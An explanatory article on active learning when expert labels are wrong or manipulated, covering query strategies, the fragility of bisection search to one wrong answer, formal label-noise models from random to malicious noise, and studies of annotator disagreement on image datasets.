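# Active learning when expert labels are wrong or manipulated

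## How a classifier learns by asking an expert

Active learning is a way of training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Classifiers learn from labelled examples, which are inputs whose category is given. In passive learning, the usual method, somebody draws examples at random and annotators label all of them. In active learning, the training program (the learner) chooses which examples to send for labelling, and each choice depends on the answers so far. The person who answers is the expert. The theoretical literature uses the word "oracle", which suggests that the answers are always right.

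Active learning dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s, and most work on it since then has assumed that the expert's answers are right. But experts make mistakes, disagree with one another and occasionally lie, and an outsider may tamper with the examples they see. A wrong answer can do harm in two ways, because the classifier trains on it and the learner also uses it to decide what to ask next.

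Active learning is used because labelling data can take a lot of time and expertise. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) reports that marking the individual speech sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording, and that marking gene and disease names in biomedical text usually requires biologists with doctorates. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) reports that ImageNet, the collection of some 15 million labelled pictures behind much of the progress in image recognition, took 48,940 annotators more than two years to label.

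### The loop

Most active learners follow the same routine, which Dasgupta sets out in a few lines of pseudocode in *Two faces of active learning*. The learner starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples, picks a handful at random, gets their labels and fits a model to them. A rule called the query strategy then scores every example still in the pool, and the learner sends the one with the best score to the expert as a query. The learner adds the expert's label to the old ones, refits the model on the whole set, and repeats the process from the scoring step.

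The routine ends when the label budget, the number of labels somebody is willing to pay for, runs out. Researchers have proposed rules for stopping once the model stabilizes, but in Settles's experience money or some other outside limit usually ends the process first.

The loop has no step for checking the expert's answer. As Settles describes it, once the expert replies, the learner adds the labeled example to the training set and continues learning in the standard way.

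When the expert's answers are right, active learning can need far fewer labels than passive learning. Settles gives a toy example with 400 points in two overlapping clouds, one for each category. A model trained on 30 randomly chosen points classified 70% of the remaining points correctly, while the same kind of model reached 90% when it chose the 30 points itself. On a real task, telling messages about baseball from messages about hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 81% with active learning and 73% with random choice. But Settles also cites experiments in which active learning needed more labels than passive learning, and he grants that publication bias may make the overall record look better than it is.

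### Where the queries come from

The routine above is for the pool setting, where all the unlabelled examples are available at once and the learner ranks them before asking for any labels. In the stream setting, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide immediately whether to pay for each label. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner devised a classic stream learner that keeps track of every candidate classifier consistent with the labels so far. It queries a new example only if the candidates disagree about its label, and otherwise infers the label they agree on.

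In a third approach, the learner invents its own examples, but this works badly when people label them. When Lang and Baum tried it on handwritten characters, many of the images the learner produced were unrecognisable hybrids of several symbols, so the annotators had no right answer to give. Drawing queries from real data mostly avoids this problem.

### Measuring uncertainty

The commonest query strategy is uncertainty sampling, which picks the example on which the current model is least sure. IEEE's *Active learning*, a reference page, calls it the default and the baseline for every new method. It requires a model that gives a probability P(y | x) to each possible label y of an input x. Write y₁ for the most probable label and y₂ for the runner-up. Three measures are in general use:

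- Least confidence: query the x with the largest 1 − P(y₁ | x).
- Margin: query the x with the smallest P(y₁ | x) − P(y₂ | x).
- Entropy: query the x with the largest −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x), where the sum runs over all the labels.

With two categories the three always agree, since each picks the input whose probability is closest to one half. With three they can part ways. Suppose a model must label photographs as cat, dog or fox, and three photographs remain in the pool (entropy is in bits, with logarithms to base 2):

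| Photograph | P(cat) | P(dog) | P(fox) | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.12 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.44 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Least confidence and margin both select A, where cat and dog are nearly tied. Entropy selects B because the model gives fox almost no probability for A, while every class remains plausible for B. None selects C. Settles found that experimental comparisons of the three measures gave mixed results, so which one to use probably depends on the task.

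Other strategies aim for coverage or diversity, choosing queries that represent the whole pool without redundancy. Current systems tend to combine diversity with uncertainty. In *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation* (2026), the learner shortlists the most uncertain images and then selects the most varied of those. For *ALTO* (2026), a corpus on online gender-based violence in Arabic, French and Swahili, the first batch of texts came from diversity sampling alone, and later batches also relied on entropy.

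Diversity also guards against a failure that can occur even when the expert answers every question correctly. Dasgupta describes data in four clumps along a line, with 90% of the points in the two outermost. The first random labels will probably all come from those two. The learner then puts its boundary somewhere in the middle and requests labels only for nearby points, so it never corrects its error on one of the small clumps. However many more labels it requests, its classifier will have 5% error, although one with 2.5% exists.

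### Finding a threshold in ten questions

The standard demonstration of what active learning can achieve uses inputs that are single numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Inputs at or above some threshold are positive and the rest are negative, and the task is to find the threshold to within 0.001. For example, the inputs could be rescaled blood measurements, with patients at or above the threshold having a certain disease.

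A passive learner gets labels for random points and puts the threshold between the highest negative and the lowest positive. With n labels, the gap between those two points averages about 2/n, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 labels for the middle of the gap to be reliably within 0.001 of the true threshold.

An active learner can use bisection, starting by asking about 0.5. If the answer is positive, the threshold lies at or below 0.5, and the learner asks about 0.25 next. If the answer is negative, it asks about 0.75. Each answer halves the interval in which the threshold can lie, so after k answers the interval has width 1/2ᵏ. After ten answers the width is 1/1,024, just under 0.001. For a permitted error of ε, bisection needs about log₂(1/ε) labels and random labelling about 1/ε. The advantage grows as ε gets smaller. In Dasgupta's version, bisection needs about 20 labels instead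 of a million.

The learner needs few expert labels because it can infer the rest. If the pool holds 1,000 points, the expert labels ten and the learner infers the other 990 from the rule that every point above a positive is positive and every point below a negative is negative.

### The same search with one wrong answer

Now suppose the true threshold is 0.30 and the expert answers only the first question wrong, labeling the input 0.5 negative when it is positive.

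| Question | Search with correct answers | Interval left | Search with a wrong first answer | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5: positive | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5: negative (wrong) | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.25: negative | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75: positive | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.375: positive | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625: positive | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.3125: positive | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.5625: positive | 0.5 to 0.5625 |
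| 10 | 0.2998: negative | 0.2998 to 0.3008 | 0.5010: positive | 0.5 to 0.5010 |

The second search closes in on 0.5. The resulting classifier mislabels every input between 0.30 and 0.5, which is 20% of them, so in a pool of 1,000 the learner infers about 200 false labels from one false answer. A larger budget only brings its estimate closer to 0.5. The nine true answers don't reveal the mistake because they are all for inputs above 0.5, where thresholds of 0.30 and 0.5 give the same labels. Only labels for inputs between 0.30 and 0.5 could reveal it, and the learner's search has already ruled out that range.

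The size of the error depends a good deal on when the expert makes the mistake. If all the other answers are true, the search converges on the input the expert got wrong, so the error is the distance from that input to the true threshold. In the first search, a mistake on the second question (0.25) would have caused an error of 5%, and one on the fourth (0.3125) an error of 1.25%.

The passive learner, by contrast, has 1,000 random labels, one of which is wrong. About 200 of its points fall between 0.30 and 0.50, and nearly all of them are labeled positive. A threshold of 0.50 would therefore contradict about 200 labels, while a threshold of 0.30 contradicts one. A learner that picks the threshold with the fewest contradictions stays close to 0.30. At worst, the wrong label is right beside the threshold and shifts the estimate by about 0.001.

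This comparison is a little unfair, since one wrong answer in ten is a far higher error rate than one in 1,000. But even if 100 of the 1,000 random labels were wrong, scattered evenly, the passive learner would still choose a threshold close to 0.30, because 0.30 would contradict about 100 labels and 0.5 about 260. Redundancy protects the passive learner, but it requires 990 extra labels. A bisecting learner could use a small fraction of that number to ask the first question several times.

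Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, call this problem extreme brittleness and trace it to the assumption that some candidate classifier fits every label perfectly. Under that assumption, one contrary answer permanently eliminates a candidate. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, add that the learner's questions are predictable. Anyone who knows that the learner bisects knows that it will begin at 0.5, and needs to corrupt only that label.

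Still, the answers from the bad search give some evidence of the mistake. After the first answer, the expert said "positive" nine times in a row, which would be unlikely if the threshold were a random point between 0.5 and 1. If all thresholds were equally likely beforehand and each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the odds are about five to one that the first answer was a mistake. Bisection can't use this evidence because it treats every answer as final. Whether a learner that allows for wrong answers could keep most of the reduction in labels is a theoretical question, and the answer depends on what kind of mistakes the expert makes.

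### Honest, consistent and correct

Settles lists "the oracle is always correct" among the assumptions that researchers often make. In *Deep Active Learning in the Presence of Label Noise*, Mots'oehli and Baek (2023) found that most work on active learning with deep neural networks still concentrated on settings without wrong labels. Zhu writes that most theoretical guarantees rely on restrictive assumptions of low noise.

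People who defend the assumption informally tend to say that the expert is reliable, which conflates honesty with consistency. An expert is honest if they intend each answer to report what they believe, and consistent if they give the same answer whenever the same question comes up. An expert can have either quality without the other, and an expert with both can still be wrong.

A doctor who learned an outdated cut-off may sincerely believe that the threshold in the example is 0.55. She answers honestly and would give the same answers tomorrow. Bisection finds 0.55 to within 0.001, but five of her ten answers are wrong and the classifier mislabels a quarter of all inputs. Her answers are perfectly consistent with one another, without even an odd run of positives to arouse suspicion. The learner has access only to her belief about the threshold.

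The more familiar case is an expert who is honest but inconsistent. Settles notes that people become distracted or tired over time, so the quality of their labels varies. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) takes annotators' mood and fatigue into account when deciding whom to ask. If a tired expert calls the same input positive in the morning and negative in the afternoon, at least one of the answers is wrong, even if she believed both when she gave them. An expert can also be consistent but dishonest, for example by always reporting the opposite of what she believes.

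If every input has exactly one right label, an expert who is always correct must also be consistent. She need not be honest, because a liar with false beliefs will sometimes give the right label by accident. The doctor who puts the threshold at 0.55 believes that 0.5 is negative, so if she wants to mislead, she will call it positive, which is the correct label.

Consistency in this sense is a property of a single annotator. Mots'oehli and Baek count disagreement between annotators on the same item among the main sources of wrong labels, but two people can often disagree while each is perfectly consistent. The distinction is becoming more important as mixed teams replace the single expert. In *CrowdAgent* (2025), for instance, people, large language models and smaller models all provide labels.

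The doctor may have given the wrong answer at 0.5 by misreading the number, by being sincerely mistaken about that one case, or by lying once and then telling the truth. The ten answers would be identical in each case, and so would the classifier. Any difference would show only if the learner did something that bisection never does, such as asking about 0.5 again. A doctor who had misread the number would probably answer correctly the second time, while one who was sincerely mistaken or a careful liar would repeat the wrong answer.

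## Kinds of label error, from random slips to deliberate lies

Learning theorists have a standard set of models for wrong labels. The models differ in whether errors can depend on chance, the input, or the aims of someone who wants the learner to fail. A guarantee proved under one model can fail under one that allows more kinds of error.

Each label is either positive or negative. Inputs x come from some distribution, and η(x) is the probability that the expert labels x incorrectly. Random, bounded and Tsybakov noise all assume that the correct labels follow some classifier h* that the learner may output. If η(x) = 0 for every x, theorists call this the realizable case, and bisection relies on it.

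### Slips at a constant rate

Random classification noise gives every input the same chance of a wrong label:

η(x) = η for every x, with η < 1/2.

When errors are random, each label goes wrong independently of the others. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced this model with the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller for a while. Sometimes a search misses contraband, or an innocent traveller is blamed for something another person hid in his luggage. Under the model, these mistakes are equally likely for every traveller.

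At η = 1/2 the labels would carry no information. At any lower rate, h* still fits a large random sample better than its rivals do. Suppose a candidate classifier disagrees with h* on a fraction d of inputs. It contradicts a label when the candidate is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, which happens with probability

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

Because d is zero for h*, h* contradicts a share η of the labels, and every candidate that differs from it contradicts more. In the earlier example, where 10% of the labels are wrong, a threshold of 0.50 differs from the true threshold of 0.30 on 20% of inputs. It therefore contradicts 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 26% of the labels, the same 260 in 1,000 as in that example.

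Angluin and Laird thought their model suited cases where a reliable mechanism selects the examples and a separate, noisy one classifies them. They excluded cases such as a bad transmission line, which can garble the input along with its label. The model also doesn't account for some inputs being harder to label than others.

### Errors that depend on the example

Bounded noise allows the error rate to vary from one input to the next, under a cap:

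η(x) ≤ β for every x, with β < 1/2.

Its other name, Massart noise, comes from *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006), which writes the condition as |2p(x) − 1| ≥ h, where p(x) is the probability that x gets a positive label and h equals 1 − 2β. The idea predates the name, and *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) also cites Sloan's 1988 work for it. Random classification noise is the special case in which every input has a probability of exactly β of being mislabeled.

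The error rate can vary arbitrarily below the cap. It can be 0 for one input and 0.4 for its neighbour, and an adversary could have chosen both rates. Most applied work uses more restricted versions, such as one in which the rate depends only on the true label. Mots'oehli and Baek associate this kind of error with human experts, who occasionally confuse closely related classes, such as a large cat and a small dog. A radiologist who misses 2% of tumours and reports a tumour in 15% of healthy scans meets the condition with β = 0.15.

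Another version makes the error rate rise with difficulty. For a simulation in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026), Uy used the rule

η(x) = ρ + γ(d(x) − d̄),

where d(x) is the difficulty of x on a scale from 0 to 1, d̄ is the average difficulty and ρ is the average error rate. The factor γ keeps every probability below 0.45. Uy took the difficulty scores from a separate model, counting an example as hard if that model gave it a probability near one half. If ρ is 0.10 and d̄ is 0.2, the easiest examples get a wrong label about 2% of the time and the hardest just over 41%.

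A cap below one half is hard to believe right at the decision boundary, where an expert may be doing little better than guessing. Tsybakov noise has no cap. It limits how many inputs come close to one half:

P(η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t) ≤ A·t^(α/(1−α)) for every t > 0.

The probability is over randomly drawn inputs, A is a constant, and α lies between 0 and 1. Smaller values of α allow more labels that are nearly coin flips. Mammen and Tsybakov introduced a slightly stronger form in 1999, and Tsybakov refined it in *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning* (2004). Massart and Nédélec later chose the bounded condition because it was easier to interpret.

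Suppose the threshold is again 0.30, and an expert's error rate is 1/2 at the threshold and falls by 0.01 with every 0.01 of distance until it reaches zero. Her error rate has no upper bound below one half, since it gets arbitrarily close to one half near the threshold. On the input 0.301, for example, she is wrong 49.9% of the time. But her error rate is 0.45 or more only between 0.25 and 0.35, which is 10% of the inputs. In general, at most a share 2t of inputs have an error rate within t of one half, so she meets Tsybakov's condition with A = 2 and α = 1/2.

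*Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) uses a more general bound, where the error rate at distance Δ from the boundary is at most ½(1 − CΔᵇ). A larger b flattens the curve near the boundary and widens the band in which the expert is practically guessing. If inputs are spread evenly along a line, error rates within t of one half can occur only where Δ ≤ (2t/C)^(1/b). Matching the exponents gives α = 1/(1 + b), so b = 1 gives α = 1/2 and b = 2 gives α = 1/3.

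### When no candidate classifier is right

The agnostic setting drops h* altogether. It assumes only that pairs of an input and a label (x, y) come independently from some fixed joint distribution. The best-in-class error is then

ν = the smallest value of P(h(x) ≠ y) over all classifiers h that the learner may output,

and the learner's job is to get within ε of it. Hanneke and colleagues credit the setting to two works of 1992, one by Haussler and one by Kearns, Schapire and Sellie.

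Both wrong labels and unsuitable classifiers can raise ν, and its definition doesn't separate the two, so ν can differ from the expert's error rate. Suppose a disease shows up as blood values between 0.3 and 0.8, the expert labels every patient correctly, and the learner may output only thresholds. The best threshold is 0.3, which mislabels the 20% of patients above 0.8, so ν is 0.20 even though the expert's error rate is zero.

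### Opponents who choose the errors

Under adversarial label corruption, an opponent looks at n labelled examples and flips up to ηn labels of his choice. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, express such limits by giving each change a weight. Flipping a label has weight 1/η, altering an input has infinite weight, and the average weight per example must not exceed 1.

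Which labels the opponent flips matters more than how many. With 1,000 random examples and η = 0.02, the opponent can flip 20 labels. Flipping 20 at random would barely change the estimated threshold. But about 20 of the examples lie between 0.30 and 0.32, and if the opponent flips exactly those, the data fit a threshold of 0.32 perfectly.

Hanneke and Yang (2014) note in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* that some people call the agnostic setting "adversarial noise." The two overlap because an adversary who must act before sampling can only replace one joint distribution with another.

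In the malicious noise model, which Valiant proposed in 1985, the opponent can choose inputs as well as labels. With probability 1 − η, the learner gets a random input and its correct label. With probability η, the opponent supplies any input and any label he wants. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, gave him unlimited computing power and knowledge of the true classifier, the distribution of inputs and the learner's current internal state. They had hardware faults in mind as well as sabotage. Such faults can corrupt data unpredictably, and Kearns and Li thought it unsafe to assume that they would take a convenient form.

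A learner can tolerate much less malicious noise than random noise. Kearns and Li showed that, for a very wide range of problems, no learner can get its error down to ε if the malicious rate η is as high as ε. In the threshold example, suppose the true threshold is either 0.30 or 0.32, and the opponent controls 1.96% of the examples. He places all of them between those two values, with the wrong label. Genuine examples in that range also make up 1.96% of the data (2% of the remaining 98.04%). The learner therefore finds as many positives as negatives there whichever threshold is true, and more data won't help it tell which is correct. With random classification noise, it could still distinguish the two thresholds even at a noise rate of 40%.

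The label-flipper chooses which examples to corrupt but can change only their labels. The malicious opponent can replace examples completely but gets them at random, so neither is strictly stronger. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* combined the two powers in an opponent who sees the whole sample, then replaces the examples of his choice. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied whether this extra choice hurts algorithms that must run in reasonable time. They found that it makes almost no difference if the algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs. If the distribution is fixed and known, then under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any given factor there are problems where such algorithms can tolerate a rate of malicious noise that many times higher than the rate of nasty noise.

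All of these opponents come from the theory of passive learning, and a corruption rate that seems harmless there can be ruinous when the learner chooses which labels to request. An opponent who can corrupt 1% of the labels in a pool of 1,000 can flip ten, which is enough to corrupt every label that a learner using binary search requests.

### Persistent and fresh error

The formula for η(x) does not specify what happens when the learner asks the same question twice. An error is fresh if the second reply is a new draw with the same chance of being wrong, as with a slip of the finger. It is persistent if the same wrong label comes back, as it would from the doctor with the outdated cut-off. If fresh errors occur at a rate of 10%, a majority vote over three replies is wrong 2.8% of the time. If persistent errors occur at that rate, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, no matter how many replies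 it includes.

Label errors can be both random and persistent, although people tend to assume that random errors are drawn anew for each query and that persistent ones come from false beliefs. In Uy's simulation, the program flips labels at random once, before the first query, so repeating a query returns the same label. Hanneke and Yang likewise give each example in the pool one hidden label, which a request uncovers. Yan and colleagues instead let their learner query the same point repeatedly and treat the replies as independent. Two papers can therefore both assume Tsybakov noise but describe experts who behave quite differently.

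### Error and ambiguity

An error rate of η(x) = 0.4 could describe any of these:

- an X-ray that plainly shows a fracture, read by an exhausted doctor who gets it wrong four times in ten;
- a blood value shared by many patients, of whom 60% have the disease;
- an online comment that 60% of readers find insulting.

A better doctor would label the X-ray correctly. No doctor could reliably diagnose the disease from the blood value alone, but each patient either has it or doesn't, and another test might show which. For the comment, there may be no further fact that would settle the label. The formulas are the same in all three cases. The classifier h* gives the majority label and every other label counts as noise, so the comment's "noise rate" is the fraction of labelers in the minority.

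Hanneke and colleagues motivate Tsybakov noise with both blurry images, which are hard to see clearly, and ambiguous text, whose meaning is unclear. The difference doesn't matter for proving theorems, but it matters a good deal when deciding how to spend a label budget, because hiring a better expert lowers η(x), the probability of a wrong label, only for the blurry images.

Letting the expert decline to answer is one partial remedy. In the model of Yan and colleagues, she may return a positive label, a negative label or no label, and she declines at least as often near the decision boundary as far from it. If the refusal rate rises steeply enough near the boundary, the learner can find the boundary from the refusals alone. However, the model assumes that every input has a correct label, so a refusal means that the question is hard, not that it has no answer.

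### Errors fixed in advance and errors that respond

Most of the models assume that the error rate η(x) doesn't depend on the learner's earlier queries. If it does, the error rate becomes a function of both the input and the query history. This can happen even with an honest expert, who may tire after many questions or expect a tenth positive after seeing nine in a row. In the hostile version, Kearns and Li's opponent can inspect the learner's internal state before deciding what to do.

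An opponent gains less than one might expect from seeing a random sample before corrupting it. Blanc and Valiant proved that any algorithm that withstands an opponent who commits to his corruptions before the sample is drawn can be made to withstand one who sees the sample first. The modified algorithm collects a much larger sample and runs the original algorithm on a random part of it.

This result helps little in active learning, because the theorem covers samples that arrive at random and an opponent who sees the data, whereas an opponent of an active learner can watch it choose examples. The remedy also requires discarding most of the labels. The sample size in Blanc and Valiant's bound grows with the fourth power of the original. For ten examples with two possible labels and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 48 million labels, before a constant factor. It is probably pessimistic,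 but they also show that some tasks need a polynomially larger sample.

### Four hard cases

Suppose two doctors share the labelling, and each consistently applies a cut-off, one at 0.30 and the other at 0.40. If a coin toss decides who labels each input, the 10% of inputs between the cut-offs have a probability of exactly one half of a positive label. This violates the bounded condition. It also violates Tsybakov's condition, because his limit on the share of inputs within t of one half shrinks to zero as t does. Only the agnostic setting fits, with ν = 0.05.

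If the first doctor now answers 60% of the questions, the same inputs get a positive label with probability 0.6, bounded noise fits with β = 0.4, and h* is the first doctor's cut-off. If the second doctor answers 60% instead, h* moves to 0.40. The labels that count as correct therefore depend on how the questions are divided, even though both doctors judge cases as they did before. None of these models includes who gave each answer, which is the most useful fact.

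An expert can also be consistently wrong about one subgroup. The doctor with the outdated cut-off mislabels every patient between 0.30 and 0.55, so η(x) = 1 for those patients when her labels are compared with the truth. This violates every noise model that keeps the error rate below one half. If her labels are themselves treated as the truth, there is no noise and ν is zero, so a learner that copies her mistake counts as perfect.

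If the learner's classifiers can't single out the subgroup, such as the 10% of scans from an old machine, the agnostic setting applies with ν of at most 0.10. But its guarantee also concerns the supplied labels. A classifier within ε of the best could be wrong about the true state of up to 20% plus ε of patients, because it may disagree with the expert on patients she labelled correctly. Adversarial label corruption at a rate of about 10% does describe this expert's errors relative to the truth. So does nasty noise, though it also allows false inputs, which this case doesn't involve. Both models apply even though she has no hostile intent.

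An attacker can also mislead the learner by altering the input, for example by pasting a tumour into a scan. An honest expert who then reports a tumour has labelled the altered scan correctly. Models that corrupt only labels don't apply here, because the attacker changed the input. The malicious noise model does apply, but it overstates the attacker's power. It lets him attach any label to any image, whereas here he needs an image that will lead an honest expert to give the label he wants. It also fixes the share of examples he supplies, whereas an active learner's query strategy determines whether the expert sees his image at all. Malicious noise is therefore at best a rough upper bound for this case.

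The last case is an item with no right answer, such as the hybrid characters that Lang and Baum's learner produced. Formally, the agnostic setting can accommodate any number of these items, and Tsybakov noise can accommodate a few if opinion isn't split exactly evenly. But η(x) is the probability of a wrong label, and no label for these items is wrong, so the number any of the models gives for them doesn't have its usual meaning. Refusing to label the item is closest to the right response, provided that the learner doesn't treat the refusal as a sign that the question is hard but has an answer.

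### The models compared

| Model | Condition | What the error may depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | η(x) = η < 1/2 | Chance only | A customs search that occasionally misses contraband |
| Bounded (Massart) noise | η(x) ≤ β < 1/2 | The input, up to a cap | A radiologist who overlooks some tumours and over-reports others |
| Tsybakov noise | P(η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t) ≤ A·t^(α/(1−α)) | The input, with near-guesses rare | A photo collection in which a few pictures are very blurry |
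| Agnostic setting | Fixed joint distribution with best-in-class error ν | The input, in any way that stays fixed | A clinic whose doctors use different cut-offs |
| Adversarial label corruption | At most ηn of n labels flipped | The whole sample and the opponent's aims | An annotator bribed to pass certain fake reviews as genuine |
| Malicious noise | Each example is the opponent's with probability η | The true classifier, the learner's state and the opponent's aims; inputs can be false too | A spammer who writes messages and reports them as legitimate mail |
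| Nasty noise | The opponent replaces a share of about η, of his choice | The whole sample and the opponent's aims; inputs can be false too | An insider who rewrites selected records in a finished dataset |

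## Whether asking about hard cases collects more wrong labels

Bounded noise and Tsybakov noise both allow an expert's error rate to rise near the decision boundary, which is also where uncertainty sampling finds its queries. Many researchers suspect that active learning therefore collects more than its share of wrong labels. Goel, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Active Learning from Unreliable Labels via Neural Collapse Geometry*, write that the usual query strategies often amplify annotators' errors because they keep selecting mislabelled examples. Written out as premises, the argument is:

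1. The learner asks about examples near its decision boundary.
2. Experts make most of their mistakes on those examples.
3. A mistake there does more harm than a mistake elsewhere.

Therefore, when labels are noisy, active learning can do worse than random labelling.

The conclusion is only that this can happen, and the bisection search is enough to show it, since one wrong answer ruined the search. It is harder to say whether it happens with the learners, budgets and error rates found in practice. That depends on how strongly each premise holds.

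### The argument in numbers

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 examples in a pool are hard, and that the expert mislabels 30% of the hard examples and 5% of the others. If a learner asks her to label 100 examples chosen at random, about 20 will be hard and 80 easy, and she will mislabel about 6 of the hard ones and 4 of the easy ones. If the learner instead chooses 80 hard examples and 20 easy ones, she will mislabel about 24 of the hard ones and 1 of the easy ones. The learner's error exposure (the share of its acquired labels that are wrong) is then about 25%, compared with 10% for random selection, even though the expert and the number of labels are the same.

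If s is the share of queries that go to hard examples, the exposure is

0.30s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.05 + 0.25s.

A learner that is worse at finding hard examples, with s = 0.4, has an exposure of 15%. The expert's error rate on hard examples matters just as much. If she mislabelled 10% of them instead of 30%, exposure would be 9% for the original learner and 6% for random labelling. The gap between the original learner and random labelling also closes as the budget grows, because the hard examples run out. The learner uses up all 200 of them in its first 250 queries, and its exposure falls to 15% after 500. Once the expert has labelled the whole pool, exposure is 10% regardless of the order.

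The expert from the Tsybakov example, whose answers near the threshold of 0.30 are close to guesses, is a more extreme case. She mislabels 23% of randomly drawn inputs, but her error rate averages 46% on the ten inputs that bisection visits when every answer is correct. Few searches would stay on that path, though. If her first answer is wrong and the rest are right, the search moves away from the threshold to inputs that she finds easier. This is the search that went badly wrong in the earlier example, even though her error rate over its ten questions averages only 25%.

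So the harm wrong labels do can depend on more than their number. Uy uses "exposure" for how many wrong labels the learner acquires and "location" for where they fall. If exposure is the problem, the remedy is to get better answers to hard questions by asking twice, passing them to a more senior expert or letting the original expert decline. A problem with location comes from the query strategy itself.

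### Queries near the boundary

With two categories, uncertainty sampling picks documents near the boundary almost by definition, because the predicted label switches where the probability is one half. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) makes the same point about BALD, a strategy that runs a neural network several times with different parts switched off at random and picks the documents on which the runs disagree most.

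However, this boundary is the current model's. Both strategies rely on the model's predicted probabilities, which a biased first batch of labels may distort. Bisection starts at 0.5, 0.2 away from the true threshold, because the learner knows nothing yet. An expert who struggles only with inputs close to 0.30 would answer that question easily. The premise therefore supports the argument least early in training, when the model's boundary may be far from the true one. It also doesn't apply to strategies that aim only for coverage or diversity, since they don't look for the boundary.

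### How often people mislabel, and what

Human error rates can be very high. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) uses CIFAR100N, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, where 40.2% of the human annotators' labels are wrong. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues, 2025) uses music clips that 44 crowd workers sorted into ten genres. Accuracy averaged 73% but varied widely between workers, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

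Mots'oehli and Baek say medical data are often complex enough that experts make mistakes too, though specialists presumably make fewer in their own fields than crowd workers do.

The argument requires errors to gather on particular examples, and an average error rate doesn't show whether they do. Shafir and colleagues tested for this in CIFAR100N. They marked every photograph as correctly or wrongly labelled, then predicted each mark from the marks of the 20 most similar photographs. The predictions were right about 65% of the time. They compare this with the 50% or so that they would expect from evenly scattered errors, and conclude that wrong labels form clusters. This comparison makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Since 59.8% of the labels are correct, a rule that called every label correct would be right 59.8% of the time. The 65% also comes from the same photographs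 that supplied the marks. There is probably some clustering, but this test doesn't show that it is strong.

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, examined disagreement between annotators in two image sets. CIFAR-10H has 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by 51 people. FER+ has 3,572 test pictures of faces, and up to ten people labelled the emotion in each. At least one person dissented on 64% of the CIFAR-10H photographs and 72% of the faces.

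These two percentages look alike but mean quite different things, because an image labelled by more people is more likely to get at least one wrong label by accident. If each of 51 people gave a wrong label 2% of the time, purely by accident, 64% of photographs would have a dissenter (1 − 0.98⁵¹) even if none of the photographs were hard. Ten people would need an accidental error rate of about 12% to produce dissent on 72% of the faces. The average entropy of the votes also suggests more disagreement in FER+. For CIFAR-10H it is about what two dissenters out of 51 would produce, and for FER+ about what two out of ten would.

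Some of the disagreement is systematic, however. In CIFAR-10H it is greatest for deer, which people confuse with horses, and cats, which they confuse with dogs. In FER+ it is greatest for contempt, disgust and fear. The examples people find hard tend to lie between two related categories, where one would expect a classifier's boundary to run.

### Whether people and models find the same examples hard

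The argument that asking about hard cases collects more wrong labels depends on the same examples confusing both the expert and the model. Much of the literature assumes they do. Ahadi and colleagues, following Du and Ling (2010), reason that if a classifier is unsure about an example, the labeler will be less confident too, and they build this into their simulated labelers.

Singh and Pakrashi checked the assumption by training eight image classifiers from three families of neural network. They ranked the test pictures by each model's uncertainty and by human disagreement, then measured how well the rankings matched. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropy of all eight models raised them only to 0.36 and 0.57.

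They conclude that model uncertainty largely fails to track human ambiguity. Their chief worry is about a classifier in use, which may decide ambiguous cases confidently without anyone reviewing them. On CIFAR-10H, all eight models agreed on 78% of the photographs that divided people. Active learning raises the reverse question, which is how often people disagree about the pictures that confuse the models. Their counts answer that as well:

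| Test set | People divided, where models disagree | People divided, where models agree | People divided, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 85% | 60% | 64% |
| FER+ | 88% | 59% | 72% |

If a learner asked only about CIFAR-10H photographs on which the models disagree, 85% of them would be contested, compared with 64% in a random draw. That is 1.3 times as many, while the learner in the numerical example found hard cases four times as often as a random draw. With a factor of 1.3, that learner's exposure would be 11.5% instead of 25%. The 11.5% is probably too low, because the factor can't exceed 1.55 when 64% of all photographs count as contested. But it shows how much the 25% depends on the assumption that the learner is very good at finding what the expert finds hard.

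The correlations in Singh and Pakrashi could mislead in either direction. If much of the dissent on CIFAR-10H comes from accidental slips, no model could predict it, so the correlations understate how well models identify the hard photographs. But the eight models were trained on tens of thousands of labels, so the correlations may overstate how well a model with 100 labels would identify them. Such a model is often unsure only because its training data included nothing similar, and a person may find the same example easy.

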